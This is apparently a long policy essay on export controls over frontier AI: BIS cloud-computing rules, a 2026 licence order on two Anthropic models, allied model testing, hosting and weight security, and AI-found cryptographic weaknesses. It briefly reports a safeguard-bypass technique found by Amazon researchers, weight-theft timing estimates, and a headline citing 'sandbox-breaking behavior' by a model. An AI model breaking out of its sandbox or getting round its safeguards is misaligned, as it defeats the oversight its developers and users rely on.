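BIS was already concerned about rented computing in 2023, when it said in a notice that it was still considering a response, according to Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025). It later responded with the Diffusion Rule, which presumed, through 4E091, that some cloud services for Chinese customers would end in an unlicensed export of the trained model. After BIS stopped enforcing that rule, a weaker policy remained. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) describes that policy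 as a warning that training models for companies headquartered in China could be a sign of a prohibited weapons or military-intelligence use.

The new rule controls the hardware instead. An exporter needs a licence for advanced chips or servers if it knows that a foreign data centre will use them to provide more than a set amount of computing to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Subsidiaries elsewhere count if their ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The requirement also applies to chips already installed abroad when their owner begins serving such customers on that scale.

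The rule matters for joint development because it extends beyond the company that signs the rental contract. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule covers customers who train models for a Chinese company, take part in training for one, or provide models to one. A Singaporean laboratory that trained a model with a Chinese partner could therefore trigger the requirement even if no Chinese employee ever logged in to the data centre.

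The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak number of operations a second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s or 334 of the newer B200s would exceed the limit. Data centres that share workloads count as one.

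A project that stayed just below the limit with 757 H100s, and ran them at 40 per cent of peak speed, would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in ninety days. That is less than a fortieth of the old threshold for model weights and less than a four-hundredth of a frontier run of 10^27. The rule would therefore prevent an unlicensed joint frontier run on foreign servers, but it would leave ample computing power for the small trials in which researchers develop most new methods.

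The rule has other gaps. It covers only data centres outside the United States, because chips installed inside the country have not been exported. It also exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, provided that the supplier reports the arrangement. Finally, it does not limit what laboratories tell each other, so an American and a Chinese laboratory could exchange training recipes and then train separately, each on its own chips.

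Its legal basis is open to challenge. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has authority to regulate computing services without a new statute, particularly since BIS had asked Congress for one. BIS also maintains that its 2023 rules already required a licence where a Chinese company was the buyer or rented more than half of a data centre's computing. National Law Review treats this as a retroactive ban that will surprise many companies. Data centres already above the new limit have ninety days from 19 November to obtain a licence to continue, and BIS will consider applications case by case.

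### Other lists and other countries

The State Department runs a separate system for military items, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The ITAR's definition of development opens with the same words as the EAR's. The ITAR also controls "defense services", which include helping a foreign person to design or develop a weapon. The State Department has taken the view that this applies even when the help draws only on public information, which makes it close to a direct control on teaching. It would cover joint work on a targeting model for a missile, but not joint work on a general-purpose model that a missile designer might later use.

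Most allied countries base their export control lists on the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, in which 42 states agree on common lists and apply them through their own laws. The common lists have no entry for general-purpose AI models. Adding one would require consensus among all members, including Russia.

The European Union's dual-use regulation copies the Wassenaar list and therefore has the same gap. It controls listed technology that leaves the EU, including by email or telephone, but has no general rule on deemed exports, so a company in Paris can usually explain listed technology to a Brazilian employee in the same office. European law is stricter on research, however. It exempts basic scientific research, which means work aimed mainly at new knowledge of fundamental principles and not at a practical goal. An experiment to make training cheaper has a practical goal, so in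 Europe its results would be exempt only once published, whereas in the United States the intention to publish is enough.

Britain kept the EU's export control list after Brexit. It can also restrict the sharing of technology within the country if the person sharing it knows that it may help a foreign programme for weapons of mass destruction. Its Academic Technology Approval Scheme vets many foreign researchers in sensitive subjects before they arrive. Vetting suits unfinished work better than the American approach in one respect, because officials don't have to classify each piece of information in advance. But it relies on a researcher's subject and nationality, which are only a rough guide to what they will learn.

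China keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts, and it can list a technology even if no related product is listed. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added technology for recommending personalised content and several kinds of speech and language AI to the catalogue. A company needs a licence to transfer a restricted technology abroad.

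Meta's purchase of Manus led China to apply these rules to a whole company. Manus makes AI agents, and its Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore before Meta announced the deal in December 2025. The following month, China's Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether the purchase complied with Chinese law on export control, technology exports and overseas investment. Beijing evidently did not accept that moving the company and its staff had put technology developed in China beyond its reach. The United States would find it hard to make a similar claim over a training method, because its rules don't name any.

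### An engineer and a visiting researcher

Suppose a French researcher from a Paris laboratory spends a month with a developer in San Francisco, and an engineer there explains an unreleased method for training models to reason. The developer does not plan to publish the method.

The explanation is a release to a foreign person, and if the method counts as technology under the EAR, the developer has made a deemed export to France. The fundamental research exclusion doesn't apply, because the developer is keeping the method secret. But no entry on the Commerce Control List covers the method or the model it is for, so the method is EAR99 and the developer needs no licence. The developer could also email a written description of the method to Paris without a licence.

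The developer could ordinarily give the same explanation to a Chinese citizen who worked for the same Paris laboratory. If the visitor represented a company on BIS's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American items, the developer would probably need a licence, because for many of those organisations the requirement extends to unlisted items.

An entry for training methods would change the answer, depending on its terms. If BIS required a licence for China but not for France, the developer would need one to brief the Chinese colleague but not the French researcher. If the team had always intended to publish and was free to do so, it could brief both without a licence.

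The two laboratories might then decide to try the method together. The November rule wouldn't apply if they used the developer's own cluster in San Francisco, but it would apply if they used a thousand H100s in Malaysia, the Paris laboratory belonged to a Chinese parent, and the chips were for its use. Either way, the visitor would already have learned the method before anyone had to check how many chips were involved.

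## The June 2026 licence order on two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic to impose licence requirements on two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, using its power to set such requirements for individual companies. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this the first time the United States had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Anthropic had already released both models, but the order also covered the company's foreign employees, who help build its next models.

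### Eighteen days in June

Some accounts confuse two generations of Mythos. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic introduces 'Claude Mythos 5' and 'Claude Fable 5'* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and limited it to about 200 organisations through Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) dates Mythos 5 itself to April. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives 9 June as the release date of both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the only two models named in the order.

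Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, and the same is true of the later 5.1 versions. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public and gave the less guarded Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners.

In a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could receive either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). United States citizens and permanent residents were exempt. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

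Lutnick's second letter is dated 26 June, two weeks after the first. (Mayer Brown says one week, but its own dates for the letters are two weeks apart.) Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes the main provision, under which Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own foreign employees. The annex listed more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The controls on Fable 5 remained in place.

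A third letter, dated 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. As of 30 June, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations and was still coordinating with the government over the other Glasswing partners, even though it no longer needed a licence to supply them.

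By November Anthropic had released a newer model, Mythos 5.2. Organisations can apply for it through the company's verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Enterprise customers outside the cybersecurity programme can also use it, but only through a product that scans code for flaws.

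### How dangerous was the weakness?

Lutnick wrote that there was an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern obtaining or using the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The immediate cause of the order was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, who had recently left his job as White House AI adviser, set out the administration's case in a post reproduced in *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (2026).

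Sacks argued that Fable was Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails failed, people who shouldn't have Mythos's hacking abilities would get them. He said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and imposed the control only after the company refused.

Anthropic disputed how serious the weakness was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that officials had given the company only verbal evidence, and that the technique was narrow and had exposed a few minor, already known flaws. Government testers and others had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards before release without finding a method that defeated them broadly. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

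Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and several less capable ones found them too, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If those results are right, keeping Fable from Chinese intelligence because of this technique achieved little. But the government also had to consider what the next technique might make possible, which these tests couldn't show. Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a way to defeat the safeguards broadly.

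Anthropic ended the dispute by training a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses more harmless programming requests. The company says that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that judgement covers the old safeguards, the testers were less worried about them than the commerce secretary was.

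Some observers suspected a political motive behind the order. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In August a judge ruled that the label was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The ruling didn't concern the export order, but it makes the suspicion reasonable. But the warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that had little to gain from a shutdown.

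### Two legal grounds

Lutnick cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. BIS has often sent chip companies letters giving this kind of notice about particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

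Mayer Brown found little precedent for using these powers on a model. The department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Lutnick's letter didn't name any item that the models were needed to develop, produce or use, although the EAR's definition of technology requires one. The order also treated remote use as an export, contrary to BIS's published opinions on cloud computing, and used a provision about countries such as China and Russia to require a licence for a programmer in Canada.

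Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* focuses on remote use. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. Fable's users never see the weights or code. The department could reply that users can still copy the model's abilities by distillation. The essay responds that the deemed-export rule exempts object code even though people can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from it. The comparison is imperfect, since developers have distilled Claude on an industrial scale.

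Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, under which some individual answers count as technology because they help people make or use controlled hacking tools. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the department would then have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop those answers.

The courts never decided whether the order was lawful. Legion, a legal software company whose developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. It dropped the case after the government withdrew the order, as Sawicki (2026) reports in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. The government therefore kept its claim that it could issue another such order.

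### The people who build the models

The legal case for the order is strongest where it applies to employees. Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay both treat the weights as the technology itself, so an engineer who handles them probably receives a release of technology even if a customer doesn't. A court could have struck down the order for customers and upheld it for staff. The Biden administration's rule on model weights had avoided this result by exempting deemed exports.

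*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) says that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born, and concludes that such a ban locks out most of the laboratories' engineers. This overstates the ban's reach, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents.

If the order covered a third of Anthropic's researchers, and they had done no work for two weeks, the company would have lost a third of fourteen days, or about 4.7 days of research. With methods improving tenfold a year, the rate used earlier, that delay equals a factor of 10^(4.7/365), or about 3 per cent of effective computing power.

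The real loss was probably much smaller, since those researchers could still use Anthropic's other models and work on other projects. If losing the two models reduced the affected staff's output by 30 per cent, a figure borrowed from OpenAI's survey on coding agents, Anthropic lost about a day and a half. An average could still hide a serious loss, for example if one of the excluded engineers was the only person who understood a failing system.

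Rozenshtein warned that the ban might exclude researchers needed to repair the safeguards. Anthropic finished the repair, although its foreign staff had no exemption for Fable 5 until the order ended. Those staff may have been able to help without using Fable 5, because the filter is a separate, smaller AI system.

A permanent ban would do far more harm. Foreign researchers would have reason to leave, and would take their know-how with them. A rule meant to keep American methods from foreigners could then spread those methods faster than the partnerships it prevented would have.

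The order named only two models, so it also did not cover unfinished ones. One of the unreleased Anthropic models in METR's November report finished training in July, so it was probably still in training in June. A foreign engineer could therefore keep building a newer model while barred from one that the public had been using three days earlier.

In a considerable concession on 26 June, Lutnick exempted all of Anthropic's foreign employees in one clause instead of requiring the usual separate application for each person. The quoted text does not distinguish between British and Chinese citizens. The government had evidently decided that it could tolerate the risk from these employees, or that it couldn't license them one at a time without damaging the company. The letter covered access to a model, not knowledge of how to make one, so the government was not conceding that these employees carry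 away nothing valuable.

The exemption also covered only Mythos 5, so for four days Anthropic's foreign staff could use this less guarded version of the model without a licence but needed one for the more guarded version. Officials were probably thinking mainly about customers when they drafted the exemption.

### Reactions at home and abroad

On 18 June four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether other models had the same abilities, what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted, and whether other developers would receive similar letters. They also asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public-notice process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, had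 already asked the administration to lift the restrictions.

Semafor reports that European officials and other allies were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington. American officials complained that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That concern may help explain why American institutions got the model back first.

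Foreign developers saw a chance to win customers. The day after the order, China's Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 and promoted it as available across borders. Japan's Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser treat both companies' actions as responses to the order. Z.ai can't have built its model in a day, so the order can have affected only the release's timing and advertising.

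Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, rose from under 2 per cent in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before June. The order gave foreign customers another reason to switch to these models, as many were already doing.

Anthropic told prospective investors in October that similar government action could happen again, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said yes when asked that month whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, as Stan (2026) reports in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*. He added that Anthropic had come under controls within two hours of refusing to pull back its model.

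The threat is credible because the government has already carried it out once. But the military-intelligence provision requires a judgement about who might obtain an item, and a developer's refusal to cooperate doesn't show who might. Officials who describe the power as a way to discipline developers make it easier for the next plaintiff to argue that they are misusing it. For a foreign partner, Michael's view means that a dispute between an American developer and its government could end a joint project in an evening.

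### A similar letter about an unfinished model

BIS could send the same kind of letter about a model still in training, and the order would in some ways be easier to apply. Only employees and a few partners use such a model, and the developer can find out their nationalities. There would be no public shutdown and no customer like Legion to sue. The government doesn't publish these letters, so outsiders might never learn of the order unless the developer disclosed it. The legal argument for the order would also be stronger, because people who train a model work directly with its weights and source code.

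Deciding what to control would be harder for a model still under development. Lutnick could name two products, but an unfinished model is a series of saved copies that changes from week to week. A letter that covered only those copies would leave the training recipe uncontrolled, as the old entry for weights did. Officials would also have to judge the danger before anyone had tested the finished model, whereas in June they at least had Amazon's report.

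The June order also does not show how much lead time such a control would protect. It lasted eighteen days, while the best open-weight models trail the frontier by months, and its stated purpose was to keep hacking abilities from hostile intelligence services rather than to slow research. The order is more informative about the treatment of allies because, unlike most export controls, it required the same licence for a British engineer as for a Russian one.

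## Sharing unreleased models with allied governments

British officials had been testing unreleased American models for two years by the time of the June order. An ally can see or run frontier AI in several ways without helping to build it. These arrangements differ in what crosses the border and how much the ally keeps afterward.

| Arrangement | What crosses the border | What the developer keeps to itself | Who can end it | What the ally keeps afterwards |
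|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The model's answers and some details of its safeguards | Weights and training recipe | The developer or the US government | Test results, better tests, experienced testers |
| Trusted-partner access | Answers, code and lists of software flaws | Weights and training recipe | The developer or the US government | Repaired software |
| Hosting abroad | Chips, and weights in some form | Training recipe and, ideally, the decryption keys | The developer, the US government or the host | Buildings, power and perhaps chips; the weights too if security fails |
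| Sharing a finding | A fact, and perhaps the method behind it | The model that found it | Nobody, once the ally knows | The finding |

### Testing before release

In November 2023 Britain set up a state institute to test frontier AI, and the United States soon followed. The two are now called the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April 2024 the governments agreed to exchange information and test models jointly. Two months later AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and shared the results with the American institute. The American institute had no agreement of its own with Anthropic until August, when Anthropic and OpenAI both voluntarily agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release.

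The institutes used such access to test OpenAI's o1 jointly, and published the results in December 2024. The American testers found that o1 solved 45 per cent of 40 public hacking exercises, against 35 per cent for the best comparison model. It solved three cryptography exercises that none of the other models had solved. In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview while Anthropic was withholding it from the public. It was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Britain learned what the model could do to a weakly defended network without holding the model's weights.

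Government testers now get deeper access than customers do. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had given AISI versions of ChatGPT Agent that didn't refuse harmful requests, and had let its testers read the safety monitor's reasoning. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. CAISI found two flaws that together let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

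This is an active relationship in the Bucy Report's sense, with repeated questions and answers over months, but the ally does much of the teaching. British testers learn how OpenAI builds its safeguards and where they fail, but not how it chose its training data. Britain has probably learned more about building models by hiring people who had built them, such as AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

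Early access alone does little to help a country build its own models. Suppose its AI researchers, rather than its testers, had an unreleased agent for a month before everyone else. If the agent sped up their progress by 43 per cent and effective computing power grew tenfold a year, as assumed earlier, they would gain an extra 0.43 months of progress. That would multiply their effective computing power by 10^(0.43/12), an increase of about 9 per cent. Testers spend the month looking for faults, so their country gains less.

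The institutes can also cooperate on models that neither country made. They published their joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before the date set for releasing all its weights. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the testers found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. Defenders had a few days' warning before anyone could download the model and remove its safeguards.

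### Trusted partners and who chooses them

Partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing use the model on their own systems, mostly to find flaws before attackers do. OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, while planning to release the rest of the model broadly.

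Few foreign members are publicly known. The outside organisations Anthropic named when it launched Glasswing in April, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, were all based in the United States. HSF Kramer describes the early users as cybersecurity vendors, major technology companies and the US government. The programme later expanded abroad, reportedly to the South Korean telecommunications company mentioned earlier. Britain's access to Mythos Preview is well documented, but AISI had it to test the model, rather than to let a ministry search its own networks for flaws.

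A partner that loses access to a model keeps the repairs it has already made. A bank that used Mythos to find and fix flaws in its software, for example, would still benefit from those fixes, but less over time as its programmers write new code and attackers get better tools. A partner also needs enough engineers to make the repairs. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that the immediate problem may be that models find flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

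For most of this period the companies chose their own partners. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government certain advanced models before release. According to HSF Kramer, the review can last up to 30 days and focuses on hacking and other national-security risks. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. It gives early access to the US federal government, so an ally that also wants early access needs its own arrangement with the developer or help from the US government.

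HSF Kramer doubts that the process is voluntary. Anthropic had previewed its model for the government and worked with officials on the risks, but the Commerce Department still imposed export controls ten days after the executive order and gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Later that month OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a smaller group at the administration's request, which it had good reason to accept after seeing Anthropic switch off two models.

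Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that by mid-July the White House had begun dictating which companies and other bodies could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). One source said Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, would put the White House in charge of approving access. Another person said future programmes like Glasswing would need explicit government approval for each partner. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases and said companies decide their timing and scope.

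The two accounts are compatible. Officials can truthfully say that no rule requires their approval, while companies ask for it anyway because they fear another licence order. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite reports that some of Anthropic's main competitors now let the government decide which customers may use their strongest models. This changes whom an ally has to persuade. A foreign bank that could once have applied to Anthropic may now depend on a White House decision, and the government has published no criteria for making it.

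### A data centre in Abu Dhabi

Hosting moves the machines, and possibly the weights, into another country. The largest such project is in the United Arab Emirates, a close partner of the United States but not a treaty ally. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule would have given eighteen close allies preferential access to chips and capped access for most other countries. The Emirates were not among the eighteen. In May 2025, the month the Trump administration abandoned that rule, the United States and the Emirates announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi.

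G42, an Emirati technology company, is building the data centres, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the first one-gigawatt section, called Stargate UAE. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that American companies would run the data centres. The Emirati side said the computing power would go to large American cloud companies and other approved providers, whose customers' identities would be checked. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale to G42 of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions that it didn't specify in its announcement.

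These public terms cover chips in more detail than models. In May 2025, the governments did not say whether OpenAI would keep the weights of its best models in Abu Dhabi. But a data centre can't run a model without a copy of its weights, so the weights of any frontier model served from the campus have to be there in some form.

Microsoft's earlier deal with G42 suggests some of the terms a developer might want. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described parts of their security agreement to Reuters that May. Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London instead of relying on Emirati courts. It was also considering protecting model weights in a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of the data centre with its own restrictions on entry. Smith acknowledged that nobody could yet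 keep weights encrypted while a model was running, and thought a solution was at least a year away.

Nvidia's newer chips can partly protect a model's weights when an allied government hosts a copy. The chips can keep the weights encrypted until they reach the processor, and the developer can send the key only after checking that the machine is running approved software. If the developer keeps the keys in the United States, it can make the local copy useless by no longer supplying them. This protection is weaker against someone who can open the machines and work on them for a long time, so control of the building still matters.

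Developers can also limit how fast data leaves the servers that hold a model's weights. A thief with a 10-gigabit connection could copy 1.4 terabytes of weights, the size of Kimi K3's, in about 19 minutes. If outgoing traffic were capped at 10 megabits a second, that would take 13 days. A fairly tight cap is practical because the text a model sends to its users needs very little bandwidth. The cap doesn't make theft impossible, but it gives security staff time to notice.

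Each side could end the arrangement but would lose something by doing so. The US government can refuse to license more chips, the developer can withhold the keys, and the host can close or seize the site. A host government that expelled the Americans would still have the buildings, the power supply and any chips it could keep running without American support. It could use those chips for Chinese open-weight models or to train its own. As long as the keys were safe, it would gain computing power but would not learn how OpenAI trains its models.

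### What Britain learned about broken encryption

In December 2026, an ally learned of a result from unreleased models without receiving the models. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government, which helped them decide what to make public and when. The companies did not name the affected algorithms or disclose their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

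VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that, in private conversations beginning in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. VandeHei also reports that the NSA has privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models.

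On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect cryptography in current use but don't pose an immediate and widespread threat. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind designed to resist quantum computers. The companies say the weaknesses they found don't affect the US post-quantum standards.

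Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the discovery the next day. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He called the discovery new and valid and said it concerned algorithms in current use. He wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer, and he referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA.

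Whitehouse's answers suggest that Britain knew more than the public did. He could distinguish the discovery from a theoretical attack on post-quantum cryptography that Anthropic had published days earlier, so he probably knew at least what kind of algorithm was affected. His word "valid" may mean that British mathematicians had checked the method, or that the NCSC had accepted the NSA's judgement. Nobody has said publicly whether Britain received the method, or how long after the Americans it was told of the discovery.

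Britain's response doesn't settle the matter either. The NCSC left its deadlines unchanged, and its chief, Richard Horne, repeated that organisations should complete the most urgent work by 1 January 2031. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what they found, are moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Whitehouse described the discovery as within the range of scenarios the agency had been considering, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. That could mean the NCSC had seen the details and found them manageable, or equally that it had seen too little to justify a change of plan.

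Germany may have been told less. Arab News' *Germany’s cybersecurity agency urges AI-proof encryption upgrades* reports that the agency, the BSI, said it saw no immediate and widespread threat "based on available information" but couldn't rule out a compromise of existing methods in the foreseeable future. This is more tentative than Whitehouse's "valid" and would fit an agency working mainly from the American announcement. LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists* reports that the head of Cloudflare, an American company that protects much of the web's traffic, said openly that it had been briefed. If Germany wasn't briefed, a private company knew more than the government of a NATO ally.

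The case also shows a limit of testing agreements. AISI's testers find only what they look for in a model, and the companies made these discoveries in their own research. VandeHei names only American agencies as recipients, and the NCSC says it heard from its US partner. Despite two years of privileged access to American models, Britain apparently did not hear directly from the companies about the most important discovery made with them.

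Washington also can't take back a finding once it has shared it, whereas it can revoke access to a model. To defend itself, Britain needs to know which algorithms to replace and how soon. The method for breaking them would also be useful for attack, and the NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, whose work includes breaking other countries' codes. The Americans could therefore name an algorithm without sharing the method, which would give an ally most of what its defenders need.

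Knowing only that a weakness exists helps a rival a little, much as stolen documents helped the Soviet bomb team decide which approaches to pursue. Foreign mathematicians now know that AI models have found weaknesses in cryptography already in use, but not where those weaknesses are. They might have been able to work out from the exact dates how quickly the models found the weaknesses, which may be why the companies also withheld the dates.

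Anthropic had been much more open in July, when researchers using Mythos Preview found an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. They also found a new attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, but only on a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes both attacks in detail because neither affected a system in use. Both sets of findings came from models that the public could not use, so the difference in openness reflects how much harm publication could do.

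### Sudden withdrawal and the risk of leaks

After the June order, the French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the allies' position with their dependence on GPS. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Although Europe was an ally throughout, it paid for its own system, Galileo, because it couldn't be sure of American promises.

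Building an alternative to American frontier AI would be harder than building an alternative to GPS. A satellite network stays useful for years, while leading models cost more and more to build and soon fall behind newer ones. But a country that loses access to an American model can use an open-weight one that is only some months behind. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves think the danger lies mostly in the future, because basic security failures still account for most successful break-ins. An ally that was cut off for eighteen days in 2026 suffered disruption but probably little lasting damage to its defences.

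Dependence also exposes allies to surveillance, a risk that gets less attention. Woodward and Rogoyski draw on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argue that a state controlling the hub of a network can watch what passes through it as well as cut others off. A foreign ministry that uses a hosted model to look for flaws in its own software sends that software, and receives the list of flaws, through a server in the United States. But Anthropic also used such monitoring to catch the companies distilling Claude, so stronger privacy for allies would make misuse by their companies harder to detect.

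The producer's fear of diversion is well founded for some of these arrangements. In the 1980s, Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg, both based in allied countries, sold controlled equipment to an adversary. A company inside Glasswing could similarly pass on a model's answers or share its login. Storing weights abroad is riskier, because a thief would need to succeed only once to get the whole model. A few dozen government testers with hosted access are a much smaller risk, since they never hold the weights and the developer would notice if they began sending millions of prompts.

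The June order made no such distinctions and would have covered a British official testing the model's safeguards for the developer's benefit. Cutting off such testers does little to prevent diversion, and the developer loses people who find its mistakes.

The producer is safe under hosted access because it keeps control of the weights, but that control also lets it withdraw access within hours. An ally that held the weights and the keys on its own soil could keep running the model through a dispute with the United States, but it would have to guard them against Chinese and Russian intelligence as well as the developer does. It would also have only one ageing model and would still need the developer's help to get the next.

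## Building frontier AI jointly with allies

An ally can test or host a finished model without seeing how the developer trained it, but if the ally's engineers help build the next model, the developer can't as easily keep the training recipe from them. The Bucy Report rated this kind of joint development as highly effective at passing on know-how. Allied states have not publicly built a frontier model together, so the best evidence comes from joint fighter aircraft programs, where governments have argued for decades about which parts of a design a partner may see.

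### The FS-X fighter

In 1985 Japan's military research institute announced that the country could develop an advanced fighter by itself, apart from the engine, for about $1 billion. After long talks with the US government, Japan agreed to start from the American F-16 instead, and the two governments signed an agreement in November 1988. Japan would pay for the new aircraft, the FS-X, and lead the project. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries would be the main contractor, and the F-16's manufacturer (General Dynamics, and from 1993 Lockheed) would be the main American subcontractor. Earlier F-16 deals had given foreign partners only the data they needed to operate, maintain and manufacture the aircraft, according to GAO's *U.S.-Japan Cooperative Development* (1995), but Japan would also get design data.

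GAO (1989) told Congress that the Defense and State Departments had negotiated the deal without consulting the Commerce Department. Members of Congress and officials feared that Japan would use F-16 technology to build up its commercial aircraft industry. President George H. W. Bush ordered a review in February 1989. Japan then accepted tighter safeguards, confirmed that the United States could have technology developed in the project, and promised American companies about 40 per cent of any production work, in addition to the 40 per cent of the development budget they already had. In August the companies' contract talks broke down over the use of Japanese technology and payment for it. The US Air Force stopped sending data, and the governments didn't settle the matter until February 1990.

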